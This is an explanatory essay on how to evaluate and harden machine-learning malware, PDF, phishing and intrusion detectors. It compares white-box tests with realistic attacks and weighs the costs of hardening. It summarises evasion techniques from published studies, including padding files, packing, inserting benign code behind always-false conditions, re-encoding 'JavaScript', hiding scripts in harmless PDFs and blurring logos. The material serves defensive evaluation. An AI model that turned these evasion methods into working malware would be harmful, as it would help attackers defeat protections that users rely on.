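Commercial malware detectors usually combine several stages, so testing one model alone can overstate or understate the risk. An earlier stage might catch an attack that evades the model, or the attacker might find a route that avoids the strongest stage. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage system built to study this. The first stage compares each file with 236 signatures of known malware. The second is a static model that examines the file without running it, and the third is a dynamic model that analyses what the program does in an emulator.

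The researchers altered 700 malicious programs by inserting material from harmless software or by adding 0.5 to 1.5 KB of padding at the end. Even the smallest padding is about four times the 128 bytes covered by Huang and colleagues' guarantee. The researchers tested four attackers and counted a program as evading the system if any of an attacker's methods worked on it. The table shows how many attacks the signatures stopped in the standard version of the system.

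| What the attacker knows | How the attacker prepares | Attacks stopped by signatures |
|---|---|---|
| No internal details | Uses a surrogate static model | about 75% |
| The signatures | Avoids signatures and uses a surrogate static model | about 25% |
| The static model | Uses the real static model | about 75% |
| The signatures and the static model | Avoids signatures and uses the real static model | about 25% |

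Having the static model didn't help attackers get past the signatures. One reason is that material copied from harmless programs can trigger a signature, and an attacker who has never seen the signatures can't avoid this. Attacks transferred to the full system more often as the attacker's knowledge increased from the first row to the last. A test that gave the attacker only the machine-learning model would have made this system look much safer than it is, because it would have relied on an unstated assumption that the signatures were secret.

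Some versions of the system saved time by sending a program to the emulator only if the static model was unsure. When this rule was too loose, attackers could defeat the whole system by fooling the static model alone, much as a page that fooled Chrome's local filter escaped Google's server checks. In the version that was fastest to train, the dynamic model stopped almost none of the attacks that got past the first two stages. It was trained on only 3,373 examples, compared with 67,611 in the standard version.

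None of the four attackers targeted the dynamic model directly. Ponte and colleagues found no stable public tools for doing so. Some published methods came without code, some depended on a testing platform that its developers abandoned in 2021, and others changed only the numbers the model receives. The emulator also took about 8.1 seconds per program, so attacking the complete system directly with up to 500 queries per program could take more than an hour per program, or about 33 days for all 700 if run one after another. The researchers compared 37 versions of the system.

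They accept that their figures are therefore an upper limit on the system's robustness. Even their best-informed attacker lacked the dynamic model and the exact decision thresholds, so this wasn't a full white-box test. They also left out programs that crashed the analysis. A malware author could cause such a crash on purpose, so a company testing its own product should include these programs and apply the rule the product uses when analysis crashes.

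## Checking which attacks the result covers

A classifier can get a perfect score in a white-box test and still miss a file altered by someone who knows nothing about the classifier, because the test covers the worst case only among the changes it allows the attacker to make.

### Two attackers with different tools

Suppose one attacker knows every weight in the toy detector and may add up to two calls to the ransomware. Another attacker knows nothing about the detector but runs the ransomware through a packer, a common tool that compresses or encrypts a program and restores it when the program runs. The detector examines files without running them, so it finds none of the five calls in the packed file and gives the file a score of 0. The table shows how both attackers do against the original detector and two attempts to improve it.

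| Detector | Knows the weights, adds two calls | Knows nothing, packs the file |
|---|---|---|
| Original | evades (score 3) | evades (score 0) |
| Negative weights changed to zero | blocked (score 7) | evades (score 0) |
| Unpacks files before scoring them | evades (score 3) | blocked (score 7) |

The version without negative weights would pass any white-box test that allows only added calls, yet anyone with a packer can beat it. The version that unpacks files has the opposite weakness. If $A(x)$ is the set of changes in the test and $B(x)$ is the set available to some other attacker, then

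$$\max_{x' \in B(x)} L\big(f(x'),y\big) \le \max_{x' \in A(x)} L\big(f(x'),y\big)$$

is guaranteed only when $B(x)$ lies inside $A(x)$. Knowing the weights helps an attacker choose well within $A(x)$ but doesn't add anything to it. Even running both tests leaves out an attacker who combines the two tricks by adding calls to a file and then packing it.

The same thing happens with images. A phishing filter that recognises bank logos might pass a test in which the attacker can change every pixel slightly. That test doesn't cover an attacker who crops a thin strip off the logo and moves the rest over. Few victims would notice, but many pixels change by a large amount. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that shifting a picture by one pixel looks subtle to a person but is usually a large change by the standard mathematical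 measures.

### From numbers back to files

Many tests work only in feature space. They change the numbers the model receives, but there may be no working file that produces the new numbers.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, worked out how feature-space attacks relate to attacks on real files. For a test on real files, they want the tester to state which edits the attacker can make, what the edited file must still do, whether it has to look normal to a human analyst, and which clean-up steps it must survive, such as the removal of dead code. Meeting these conditions usually changes more features than the attacker intended. Copying a print dialogue from a harmless app, for example, might also bring in a request for network access, which the detector could count as suspicious. If the original file $z$ has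 features $x$, the edited file $T(z)$ has features

$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta$$

where $\varphi$ is the step that converts files into numbers, $\delta$ is the change the attacker wanted and $\eta$ is the side effects. For software, the attacker generally can't calculate $\eta$ in advance and has to make the edit to find out.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack exists only if a successful feature-space attack exists, provided the feature-space attacker can make every change that real edits could cause. Conversely, a successful feature-space attack guarantees a real one if the attacker can also set every feature to any permitted value by editing the file. This is roughly true for someone who uploads an image and controls each pixel, but it is rarely true for programs.

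They then attacked Drebin, an Android malware detector that adds up weights for features such as permissions and web addresses. Their attacker had perfect knowledge and copied working pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones. Each piece sat behind a condition that was always false but hard for automated code analysis to prove false, so a filter for dead code wouldn't easily remove it. They also attacked Sec-SVM, a version of Drebin that spreads the weight over more features to force the attacker to change more of them.

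The attack evaded both detectors with every app that the editing software could process. Sec-SVM made the attacker change more features, but this took little extra effort because one piece of copied code can add many features at once. Most apps took under 100 seconds to edit. Earlier tests had measured Sec-SVM's robustness by counting changed features, so they overestimated how much harder it was to evade.

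### Why small changes are a poor stand-in

Gilmer and colleagues examined more than fifty papers on defending classifiers, mostly image classifiers. In nearly all of them, the attacker received a random input and could change it only slightly. The researchers looked for a real system whose attackers would have to keep their changes undetectable, but couldn't find a compelling one.

People who illegally stream a boxing match need to get past a copyright filter. They can crop the video, add a border or film a television screen, because viewers will accept a worse picture to avoid paying. Malware authors have even more freedom, since they have no reason to start from a random existing sample or to limit how many of the detector's features they change.

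Gilmer and colleagues also tested the leading defended classifier for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken under the small-change rules it was designed for. They fooled it on every image by altering only background pixels. In another attack, they drew a line across the digit at a random angle and tried again if the classifier still got it right. This attack used no information about the model and needed a median of six attempts.

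An attacker may not need to alter any inputs. A spammer with many different messages can send them all and rely on the filter's ordinary mistakes. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack and note that many defences make it easier because they lower accuracy on unaltered inputs. Sec-SVM had this problem too, missing 31% of the 5,952 malicious apps in Pierazzi and colleagues' test before any attack, compared with 10% for the original Drebin.

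Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with part of this argument. He thought the number of ordinary errors mattered less than whether attackers could find and repeat them, and that defenders should weigh the two kinds of error by how often attackers appear. In one comparison of image classifiers, a hardened model was the better choice only if attackers using the tested method were present at least 7.1% of the time.

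Experience with deployed systems supports the main criticism. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues had full access to machine-learning systems with millions of users. Their 2020 paper, *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, concludes that most of the relevant attackers can't make small, precise changes to a model's input and aren't restricted to such changes anyway. Someone trying to fool a camera, for instance, has to put an object in front of it or project an image rather than adjust individual pixels. The small-change test therefore includes attacks that these attackers can't carry out and misses others that they can.

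### What a small-change failure predicts

Carlini and colleagues agree that a classifier that withstands small changes may still fail against realistic attacks. But they defend the small-change test as useful because it is precisely defined and because a classifier that fails it will "almost certainly" fail under realistic conditions too.

Let $S$ be the set of feature vectors that the small-change test allows, and $R$ the set that an attacker can reach with working files. Passing the test rules out real attacks only if $R$ lies inside $S$ and the test searched $S$ thoroughly. Failing it is proof of a real attack only if $S$ lies inside $R$.

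If an attacker can upload any image, $S$ lies inside $R$, because a tiny change to the pixels leaves the picture's content intact. Carlini and colleagues' inference is therefore sound in that case. With malware, usually neither set contains the other, so the inference needs evidence.

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (April 2026) studied a detector that turns each program into an image and receives monthly updates to keep up with new malware. A white-box attack succeeded 100% of the time even when it could shift each pixel by only 2 levels out of 255. But the altered image may not correspond to any working program. When the researchers instead edited real programs by rerouting function calls through added code, only 13% evaded the detector on average.

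If attacks succeed 13% of the time, the detector still fails in practice. If results were independent, a criminal with ten different programs would have about a 75% chance of getting at least one past the detector. The attacker who edited programs saw only the detector's scores and could increase a file's size by no more than 5%, so a better-informed attacker might have succeeded more often. The same method succeeded more than 90% of the time against another detector.

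The detector failed both tests, as Carlini and colleagues would predict, but the small-change result did not show how badly it would fail against real files. When the researchers trained the detector on edited programs, the success rate of real attacks fell from 13% to 5%, but the pixel attack still succeeded every time, so someone who tracked only the pixel attack would have concluded that the training did nothing.

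### Whether hardening carries over

Developers would like to train on feature-space attacks because they are much faster to produce. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) needed about 45 seconds to create each realistic malware example and 0.002 seconds for each unrealistic one. They tested whether training on unrealistic examples protects against realistic attacks in text classification, botnet detection (spotting traffic from infected machines under remote control) and Windows malware detection.

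For text, the low-compute attack introduced typing errors, and the realistic one replaced words with synonyms. For botnets, the low-compute attack changed the traffic statistics freely, while the realistic one kept them consistent with one another. For malware, the low-compute attack changed the features, and the realistic one edited the program and checked that it still worked. The table shows each model's accuracy under the realistic attack.

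| Task | No hardening | Trained on cheap attack | Trained on realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text: film reviews | 5% | 9% | 18% |
| Text: offensive tweets | 12% | 19% | 43% |
| Text: news topics | 16% | 17% | 26% |
| Botnets: Neris | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnets: Rbot | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnets: Virut | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76% | 77% | 95% |

The easily generated examples worked fully for botnets, partly for text and not at all for malware. Using up to four times as many of them didn't help with text or malware. A third malware attack, which changed features but obeyed known rules about how they relate, didn't help either.

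Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that unrealistic examples, which take less compute to generate, help when they move inputs in the same direction as realistic ones, about as far, and by changing the same features. They compared directions using the cosine of the angle between the two changes, which is 1 when the directions match. The cosine averaged 0.88 to 0.97 for botnets, about 0.9 for text and only 0.39 for malware. The realistic malware attack also moved files about 2,000 times as far as the unrealistic one. In the botnet data, both attacks made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443.

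These conditions are plausible, but the researchers inferred them from three tasks after seeing the results. Direction alone can't explain how much the easily generated examples helped, because the text and botnet tasks had similar direction scores but very different outcomes. The botnet result also calls for caution because the realistic attack altered statistics rather than actual traffic. Dyrmishi and colleagues knew of no attack on real botnet traffic that they could have used. The practical advice is easier to accept. It is to try a small batch of easily generated examples, test the model against a realistic attack, and not generate thousands more if the first batch does nothing.

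In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) studied detectors of malicious PDFs and found a way to make low-compute training more useful. Their main realistic attack, EvadeML, inserts, deletes and swaps parts of a PDF, uses the detector's score to choose the best versions, and runs them to check that they still do harm.

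Their improvement was to stop the feature-space attacker from changing what they call conserved features, which can't be changed individually without breaking the malware. One example is the entry that makes a script run when the PDF opens. Without this restriction, the attack can evade the detector by deleting the script, and the detector then trains on examples that couldn't work as malware. Only eight of the 6,087 features in one detector, SL2013, were conserved. For each detector, the table shows how many of 100 malicious PDFs EvadeML failed to get past it.

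| Detector | No hardening | Feature-space training | With conserved features fixed | Trained on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 (file structure) | 16 | 62 | 87 | 96 |
| Hidost (file structure) | 2 | 70 | 100 | 98 |
| PDFRate (content, numerical features) | 2 | 100 | not applicable | 96 |

Ordinary feature-space training was enough for PDFRate, which classifies files by their content and metadata, but it left large robustness gaps in the two detectors that classify files by their structure. Holding a handful of features fixed closed most or all of those gaps.

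The detectors trained on EvadeML, a real attack, often did badly when Tong and colleagues tried other attacks, even though the last column makes them look like the safest choice. MalGAN, an attack that only adds features, evaded most of them every time. (Tong and colleagues didn't build actual PDFs for this attack, but argued that adding the corresponding objects would be easy.) The versions whose conserved features were kept fixed during training blocked all of MalGAN's attempts.

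Two of the other attacks required no knowledge of the detector. One put a malicious script into a harmless PDF, instead of disguising a malicious PDF, and defeated most of the detectors trained on EvadeML. The other rewrote telltale words such as "JavaScript" as numerical codes, which PDF readers decode but PDFRate's feature extractor didn't. The numerical PDFRate trained on EvadeML caught only about 30% of these files, while the version with feature-space training caught all of them. Training on a broad range of artificial attacks can therefore protect better than training on a single realistic one.

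The drift-adaptive study found no such benefit. It compared training on pixel attacks with training on edited programs, and tested each against both.

| Training | Pixel attack succeeds | Edited programs succeed | Unaltered malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 13% | 70% |
| Pixel changes up to 2 levels | 76% | 14% | 67% |
| Pixel changes up to 8 levels | 12% | 10% | 58% |
| Edited programs | 100% | 5% | 70% |

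The pixel attack in the table could change each pixel by up to 8 levels. Training on 2-level changes cut the success of 2-level attacks to about 3%, but gave much less protection against larger changes. Neither kind of pixel training clearly helped against edited programs, since the difference between 10% and 13% is smaller than the variation from month to month. Training on 8-level changes also made the detector miss more ordinary malware. A company that adopted it because of the pixel results would have had a worse detector for most of the files it was likely to receive.

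### Questions to ask about a worst-case claim

Gilmer and colleagues recommend that anyone who claims a security benefit describe at least one real system and attacker to which the tested rules apply. A reader can check this, and several other things, without rerunning the test.

- What could the attacker change, and is there a real attacker who could do no more than that?
- Did the testers alter working files, or only the numbers the model receives? If only the numbers, could anyone build a working file that produces them?
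- Where did the attacker start? Testers often pick a malicious file at random, but a criminal can choose the one that is easiest to disguise or write a new one.
- How much unaltered malware does the classifier miss, and did hardening increase that figure?
- Did anyone try simple tricks that need no knowledge of the classifier, such as packing the file, re-encoding its text or hiding the payload in a harmless document?
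- If the developers trained the classifier on attacks, did the final test include kinds of attack that they hadn't used in training?
- Does the claim cover the whole product or one model? Evtimov and colleagues found that vulnerabilities often came from the ordinary code that combined several models' outputs, which a test of any single model would miss.

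## Counting the cost of preparing for the worst case

A white-box evaluation takes engineers' time, and hardening the classifier in response usually makes it less accurate and causes more false alarms. Critics argue that a company could often prevent more harm by spending the same money on something else.

### When hardening pays for itself

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, worked out how much accuracy a company can afford to lose. An ordinary model labels a share $A$ of normal inputs correctly, and a hardened model labels $A-z$ correctly. A share $p$ of all inputs are attacks. The calculation assumes that every attack beats the ordinary model, and that the hardened model makes no more mistakes on attacks than on anything else. If an ordinary mistake costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$, hardening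 breaks even when

$$p\,c_a\,(A-z) = (1-p)\,c_n\,z$$

The left side is the saving from attacks that now fail. The right side is the cost of the extra mistakes on everything else.

Suppose a classifier with 95% accuracy on ordinary inputs handles a million inputs, of which 1% are attacks, and all 10,000 attacks get past it. A hardened version with 94.05% accuracy on both ordinary inputs and attacks would stop 9,405 of the attacks, but it would also make 9,405 more mistakes on the other 990,000 inputs. If every mistake does equal harm, hardening isn't worth giving up more than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy.

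Mistakes often aren't equally harmful. Raff and colleagues give the example of a bank that wrongly approves a loan. An honest borrower may pay the money back, but a fraudster may already have moved it abroad. The table shows the largest drop from 95% accuracy worth accepting.

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Attack costs the same as a mistake | Attack costs 10 times as much | Attack costs 100 times as much |
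|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 points | 0.9 points | 8.6 points |
| 1% | 0.95 points | 8.7 points | 48 points |

Even a rare attack can therefore justify a defence that substantially reduces accuracy. One ransomware infection may do more damage than thousands of false alarms. But the assumptions favour hardening. If it stops only half of the attacks, the equal-cost figures fall by roughly half. Even under these assumptions, the two points of accuracy that Magika lost to adversarial training would be worth it at a 1% attack rate only if a successful attack did at least twice as much damage as an ordinary mistake.

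Engineering and computing add a fixed cost, $D$. For $N$ inputs and equal costs $c$ per mistake, the condition becomes

$$c = \frac{D}{N(Ap - z)}$$

If the company above loses only half a point of accuracy, hardening prevents a net 4,500 mistakes. At a fixed cost of $90,000, each mistake would have to cost at least $20 for hardening to break even. If the accuracy loss exceeds $Ap$, hardening causes more mistakes than it prevents, so it isn't worth doing even if the engineering is free.

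The attack rate is the hardest number to estimate. Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of the model's decisions by hand. If 3,000 randomly chosen inputs include no attacks, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. This works only for attacks that the checkers can recognise, and the rate may change next year.

The answer also depends on whose losses count. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that a detector's vendor may lose very little when ransomware gets past the detector, because the vendor's contract often leaves the customer to bear the damage. A vendor that considers only its own losses will probably harden its product less than its customers would like.

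### A defence that a white-box test would reject

Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PubDef*, tried to get more protection while giving up less by preparing for a weaker attacker. This attacker downloads a public model for the same task, runs a known attack on it and sends the result to the target, but can't train a model or make many queries. The researchers chose this threat because it takes little skill and because keeping the weights secret and limiting queries don't stop it.

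They treated the problem as a game in which the attacker picks a public model and an attack method. In a small version with four public models, they trained four defended models, one against each. Choosing among these at random, with the best possible probabilities, gave an expected accuracy of 73%. A single model trained against all four public models was more than 90% accurate against each. PubDef takes this second approach, using attacks from three or four public models with different training methods.

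The researchers tested it on images against 264 attacks, one for each pairing of 24 public models with 11 attack methods. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on ordinary images, then accuracy under the most successful attack.

| Model | Small images, 10 classes | Small images, 100 classes | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.3% / 0% | 81.5% / 0% | 80.4% / 0% |
| Best adversarial training | 85.3% / 68.8% | 68.8% / 32.8% | 63.0% / 36.2% |
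| PubDef | 96.1% / 88.6% | 76.2% / 50.8% | 78.6% / 63.0% |

PubDef beat adversarial training on both measures in all three tasks. It also coped well with about 260 attacks that weren't part of its training, losing at most 7.6 points compared with the ones that were. It needed about half the computing of adversarial training, because the researchers could prepare the attacks once in advance. (Raff and colleagues say that hardening can easily multiply computing costs by 100 to more than 1,000, but the PubDef figures imply a much smaller difference.)

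A white-box attack reduces PubDef's accuracy to zero. A reviewer who insisted on white-box robustness would reject it, even though it was the best of these models against the attack it was built for. A company that chose adversarial training over PubDef for ImageNet would lose 15.6 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images. The adversarially trained model's accuracy under white-box attack can't be above 36.2%, since a white-box attacker could use the transfer attacks too. If all mistakes were equally harmful, at least 30% of inputs would have to be white-box attacks before adversarial training became the better choice. If each successful attack did 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, that threshold could be as low as 0.4%.

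PubDef's advantage is also smaller once the attacker can make queries. In the ten-class task, an attack with 1,000 queries cut its accuracy to 8.8%, compared with 67.3% for adversarial training. Adding random noise, an existing defence against query attacks, raised PubDef's accuracy under attack to 79.8%, slightly above adversarial training with the same noise. But the noise also lowered its accuracy on ordinary images from 96.1% to 88.9%, which removed most of its advantage over adversarial training on those images.

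Sitawarin and colleagues also concede that a determined attacker could train a private surrogate, an approach that worked well in the Magika study. PubDef is a reasonable choice where training data is scarce and the model stays on the owner's server, but it would be a poor one for a malware detector that anyone can install.

### What evasive phishing pages look like

Good evidence of what real attackers do would strengthen the case for preparing for weaker attackers. Apruzzese and colleagues looked for such evidence in the logs of a commercial phishing detector that classifies images of web pages. In July 2022 the detector examined hundreds of thousands of pages. It gave uncertain results for 9,174 of the pages imitating the 40 most targeted sites, and these went to human analysts.

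Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of the uncertain pages, stopping after they found 100 that looked like deliberate evasion. Most of the rest had confused the detector for ordinary reasons, such as a company's new logo or a background that kept changing. Only about one page in 46 seemed to involve evasion, so this vendor could probably have resolved more of its uncertain cases with fresh training data than with adversarial training.

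The table shows what the 100 evasive pages did. Some used more than one tactic.

| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in an altered style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several overlapping or repeated forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" wording | 6 |
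| Masking | 3 |

None of these tactics requires a copy of the model. Phishers have used blurring and similar tricks against text-recognition software for decades.

However, Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out the use of gradients. It's impossible to tell from a finished page how its author chose the blur, and they note that the only way to be certain would be to ask the attacker. They also looked only at pages the detector classified with low confidence. A successful white-box attack might make the detector label a page benign with high confidence, and that page would never have reached the analysts. Although the study is good evidence that simple tactics are common, it can't show that sophisticated ones are rare.

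Public incident reports have a similar weakness, because victims can report only the attacks they notice. The researchers searched a database of more than 1,600 AI failures and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

Contests offer a better view of how people work, though the entrants aren't criminals. In a 2021 contest, entrants had to alter ten phishing pages to fool seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded with every page against every detector. The winners, two people from the security company Kaspersky, used only 320 queries but didn't finish until the 42nd and last day. A lone entrant had finished on day 12 with 608 queries. The top three teams all relied on knowing how web pages work. Counting only queries would make the winning attack look the easiest, although it may have taken far more labour.

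A malware contest in 2020 had a round for defenders and then one for attackers. The best defence combined signatures, machine learning and a layer meant to detect probing, and it stopped 77% of the malware submitted in the second round. The winning attackers got all 50 of their samples past every detector, including this one, by hiding each sample inside another program. This method needed almost no probing, so the extra layer didn't help.

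These results partly reflect the defences that attackers currently face. Someone who can evade detection by hiding malware inside a harmless program has no reason to compute a gradient. Once detectors can unpack such files, this method stops working and a harder one may become worthwhile, as happened with image spam. Raff and colleagues argue that most companies don't need hardened models yet, but accept that attacks on the model will eventually become the easiest route if companies improve everything else. AI agents could make that happen sooner, since they can already break some research defences for a few dollars each.

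### How much access outsiders have

If outsiders rarely have access to a model, white-box attacks on it should also be rare. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work on AI systems in industry. Only 4.1% said that outsiders could both see their model and send it inputs, as a white-box evasion attack requires. Another 34.6% reported enough access for an attack that doesn't require seeing the model.

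Query limits tended towards the extremes. Of the systems, 36.5% allowed outsiders no queries, 15.6% allowed fewer than 100, and 15.5% had no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range in which many published query attacks operate. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are often too generous to the attacker. They also found that every kind of attack they examined, including white-box evasion, relied on assumptions that held for some real systems.

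The 4.1% amounts to about 11 people, and only 13.7% of respondents worked at cybersecurity companies. The survey also covered only access through channels that respondents knew of, so it can't count thefts or leaks they hadn't noticed. Some respondents may not have thought of a model inside a phone app as accessible, although a determined user can often extract it. A company rarely needs an industry average here, because it knows whether it ships its own classifier to customers.

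Network intrusion detectors, which examine traffic for signs of an attack, are usually harder for attackers to access. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, argue that gradient attacks against them aren't very practical, because outsiders can't see or query the model. The features also depend on one another, so an attacker can't change each one freely.

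Their experiments suggest that defenders may not need adversarial training even if such attacks happen. They tested about 2,200 neural network configurations with three gradient-based attacks. The best configuration had one hidden layer, about 30 features and the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. When the attacker could shift each feature by up to 0.5 (half a standard deviation for the numerical ones), fewer than 30% of attacks on this network succeeded. More than half succeeded against deeper ReLU networks with all 123 features and adversarial training. The small network was also much faster to train and classified unaltered traffic almost perfectly.

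This result is useful to anyone about to buy a larger model, but it probably overstates the small network's robustness. elShehaby and Matrawy credit ReLU's success to gradient masking, since its zero gradients give the attack less information. They treat this as an advantage, but Athalye and colleagues showed that attackers can often get around masking. All three attacks in the study relied on gradients, so none of them tests that possibility. The adversarially trained networks were also deeper and used more features, so the comparison changes several things at once. A fairer test would compare the small network with and without adversarial training, using attacks that don't rely on gradients.

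The paper's two arguments also conflict somewhat. If nobody can carry out gradient attacks on these detectors, resistance to them is a weak reason to choose the small network, and its speed and accuracy would be better reasons.

### Cheaper protection around the model

Raff and colleagues call white-box evasion "impractical" for most organisations, largely because anyone with that much access usually has easier options. For example, someone who can get into a hospital's systems to alter a scan could simply edit the patient's record. Raff and colleagues recommend reducing the attack rate by other means, such as requiring a credit card to open an account, adding hand-written rules and retraining the model every few months. Retraining is the least dependable of these, because old attacks worked well on replacement models in Shan and colleagues' experiments.

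Raff and colleagues' own examples show where the rating fails. One is the Cylance antivirus product, which Skylight Cyber beat by adding text to malware. In their view, a robust model was one of the only workable remedies, because anyone could obtain the product and study it. They also recommend considering robust models for governments, for companies that supply models to others, and wherever a successful attacker could gain a lot. These cases cover a large part of the market for security classifiers, so the paper's title is better advice for a typical business than for a security vendor.

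Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam defences, in which a classifier examines content only after three other layers of checks. The first layer looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual behaviour, such as posting too quickly. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible. The earlier layers are effective against professional spammers, who earn so little per message that they have to post a lot, but they would do less to stop someone who needs to get only one message through.

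In 2022 researchers and practitioners debated these priorities on Twitter. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, asked why his team should prioritise attacks on the model when so many other, more common attacks already got past detection. He argued that criminals can easily find the right changes to a file, and that the hard part is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious signature. He bet that Sophos would block most of the published attacks within hours if someone used them at scale.

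Battista Biggio, who co-wrote *Wild Patterns*, replied that such research makes attackers' work harder and shows that models aren't learning what people expect. He agreed that evading a whole antivirus product is harder than evading one model. Berlin's argument is strong for mass-market malware, where the vendor soon gets a sample, but it applies less to an attacker who targets one company with one file, since the damage may be done before anyone at Sophos has seen it.

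Researchers have also spent effort on problems far from these products. Of the 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, 63% ran their experiments on images, and only 5% considered malware, phishing or intrusion detection.

### Precedents from banking and software patching

Other parts of security have faced the same choice. In *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), Ross Anderson studied fraud against cash machines and other retail banking systems. The designers had worried mainly about codebreakers and other technically skilled attackers, but most of the losses came from blunders in how banks built and managed the systems. Bank staff issued extra cards on customers' accounts, for example, and thieves watched people type their PINs and then picked up discarded receipts showing the account number. Anderson partly blamed secrecy, because designers couldn't learn from failures that banks and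 governments hid.

Critics of white-box testing can reasonably say they are making the same complaint, but the precedent supports them less than it seems to. Thieves may have avoided codebreaking because the designers had made it so difficult. Many classifiers are still easy to evade for anyone who has the model, so their owners can't rely on the same difficulty to keep attackers away.

Large organisations have more known software vulnerabilities than they can fix at once, so they need a rule for choosing which to fix first. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates each vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit it in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains both systems and compared them using 139,473 vulnerabilities, of which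 attackers tried to exploit 3,852 in October 2023.

| Rule | Flaws to fix | Effort (share of all flaws) | Coverage (share of exploited flaws) | Fixes that were for exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 80,024 | 57.4% | 82.2% | 4.0% |
| EPSS probability of 10% or more | 3,735 | 2.7% | 63.2% | 65.2% |

FIRST has updated EPSS since then, so the current percentages will differ. In this comparison, the rule based on predicted exploitation required about 1/21 as many fixes as the severity rule and still covered most of the exploited flaws. But it missed 1,417 of them, compared with 686 for the severity rule. Covering the additional 731 would have taken another 76,289 fixes, or about 104 per additional flaw. Whether those fixes are worthwhile depends on how much harm a typical exploit does, which could range from very little to shutting down a hospital.

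A white-box failure rate is a little like a severity score, since it measures how badly a classifier could fail, not how likely that failure is. A team could also use an estimate of likelihood, like EPSS, but nobody has the data to build one for classifier evasion. EPSS relies on records of attempted exploits from many networks, and the phishing study shows how hard it would be to collect similar records for classifiers.

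### Claims that nobody can disprove

In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, Schneier (2010) attacks the habit of imagining the worst outcome and then acting as if it were certain. The essay is about terrorism and public policy, but its objections apply fairly well to classifiers. Worst-case thinking covers only half of a cost-benefit analysis. It also requires anyone who disagrees to prove that the worst case is impossible, and it treats ignorance as a reason to act. It can also support opposite policies. One engineer might want to keep a malware detector secret in case criminals study it, while another might want to publish it in case it has a flaw that only outsiders would find.

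This argument applies to a company that sees 90% of attacks succeed in a white-box test and plans as though 90% of real attacks will succeed. It is not an objection to running the test, which measures what an attacker could do, not how likely anyone is to do it.

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues more precisely that someone can show a system is insecure by breaking it, but no observation can show that an arbitrary system is secure. One successful attack can therefore refute a claim that a defence is sufficient, but nothing can refute a claim that a defence is necessary. To disprove that every malware detector needs white-box robustness, a critic would have to show that a detector without it is secure, which nobody can do. Even if a company went ten years without an incident, a believer could say that it had been lucky or hadn't noticed the attacks.

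As a result, Herley argues, the list of recommended defences can only "ratchet upward", because people add to it when new attacks appear but never remove anything on the basis of evidence. They then have no systematic way to rank the defences, and end up comparing one another's assumptions.

White-box testing is justified as long as it starts from a specific claim that a good attack could refute. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) recommends developing security claims this way, through counterexamples, and compares the process to Karl Popper's account of science and Imre Lakatos's account of mathematics. To go from "this classifier fails" to "this company must harden it", a tester also needs to estimate how many attacks hardening would prevent and what they would have cost.

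A company could test such an estimate by giving the hardened classifier to half of its customers and comparing losses after a year. This would work for common attacks, such as the blurred logos in the phishing study, but would provide little evidence about rare ones. If an attack is expected to hit the customer base once in 20 years, a one-year trial has about a 95% chance of recording no such attack, whether or not the hardening works.

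## Choosing which attacker to evaluate against

A company usually has to choose a defence before it knows how common the rarer attacks will be. Suppose it has tested two versions of a malware detector against common tricks, such as packing, and against attackers with full knowledge of the detector. The results in this example are invented.

| | Common attacks succeed | Full-knowledge attacks succeed |
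|---|---|---|
| Defence A (hardened) | 8% | 30% |
| Defence B (not hardened) | 3% | 90% |

If the company wants to minimise its worst loss, it compares 30% with 90% and picks A. It would pick A even if nobody had ever tried a full-knowledge attack.

If it wants to minimise its expected loss, it also needs to know what share of attempts, $q$, use full knowledge. When every success does equal harm, the overall success rates are

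$$\text{A: } 0.08 + 0.22q \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 0.03 + 0.87q$$

A does better only if $q$ is above $0.05/0.65$, or about 7.7%. If each full-knowledge success does $k$ times as much harm as a common one, the threshold is the value of $q$ for which

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{0.05}{0.60\,k}$$

For $k = 20$, that is about 0.4%, or one attempt in 240. A ratio of 20 is plausible, because someone who makes the effort to obtain the model is probably targeting a valuable victim.

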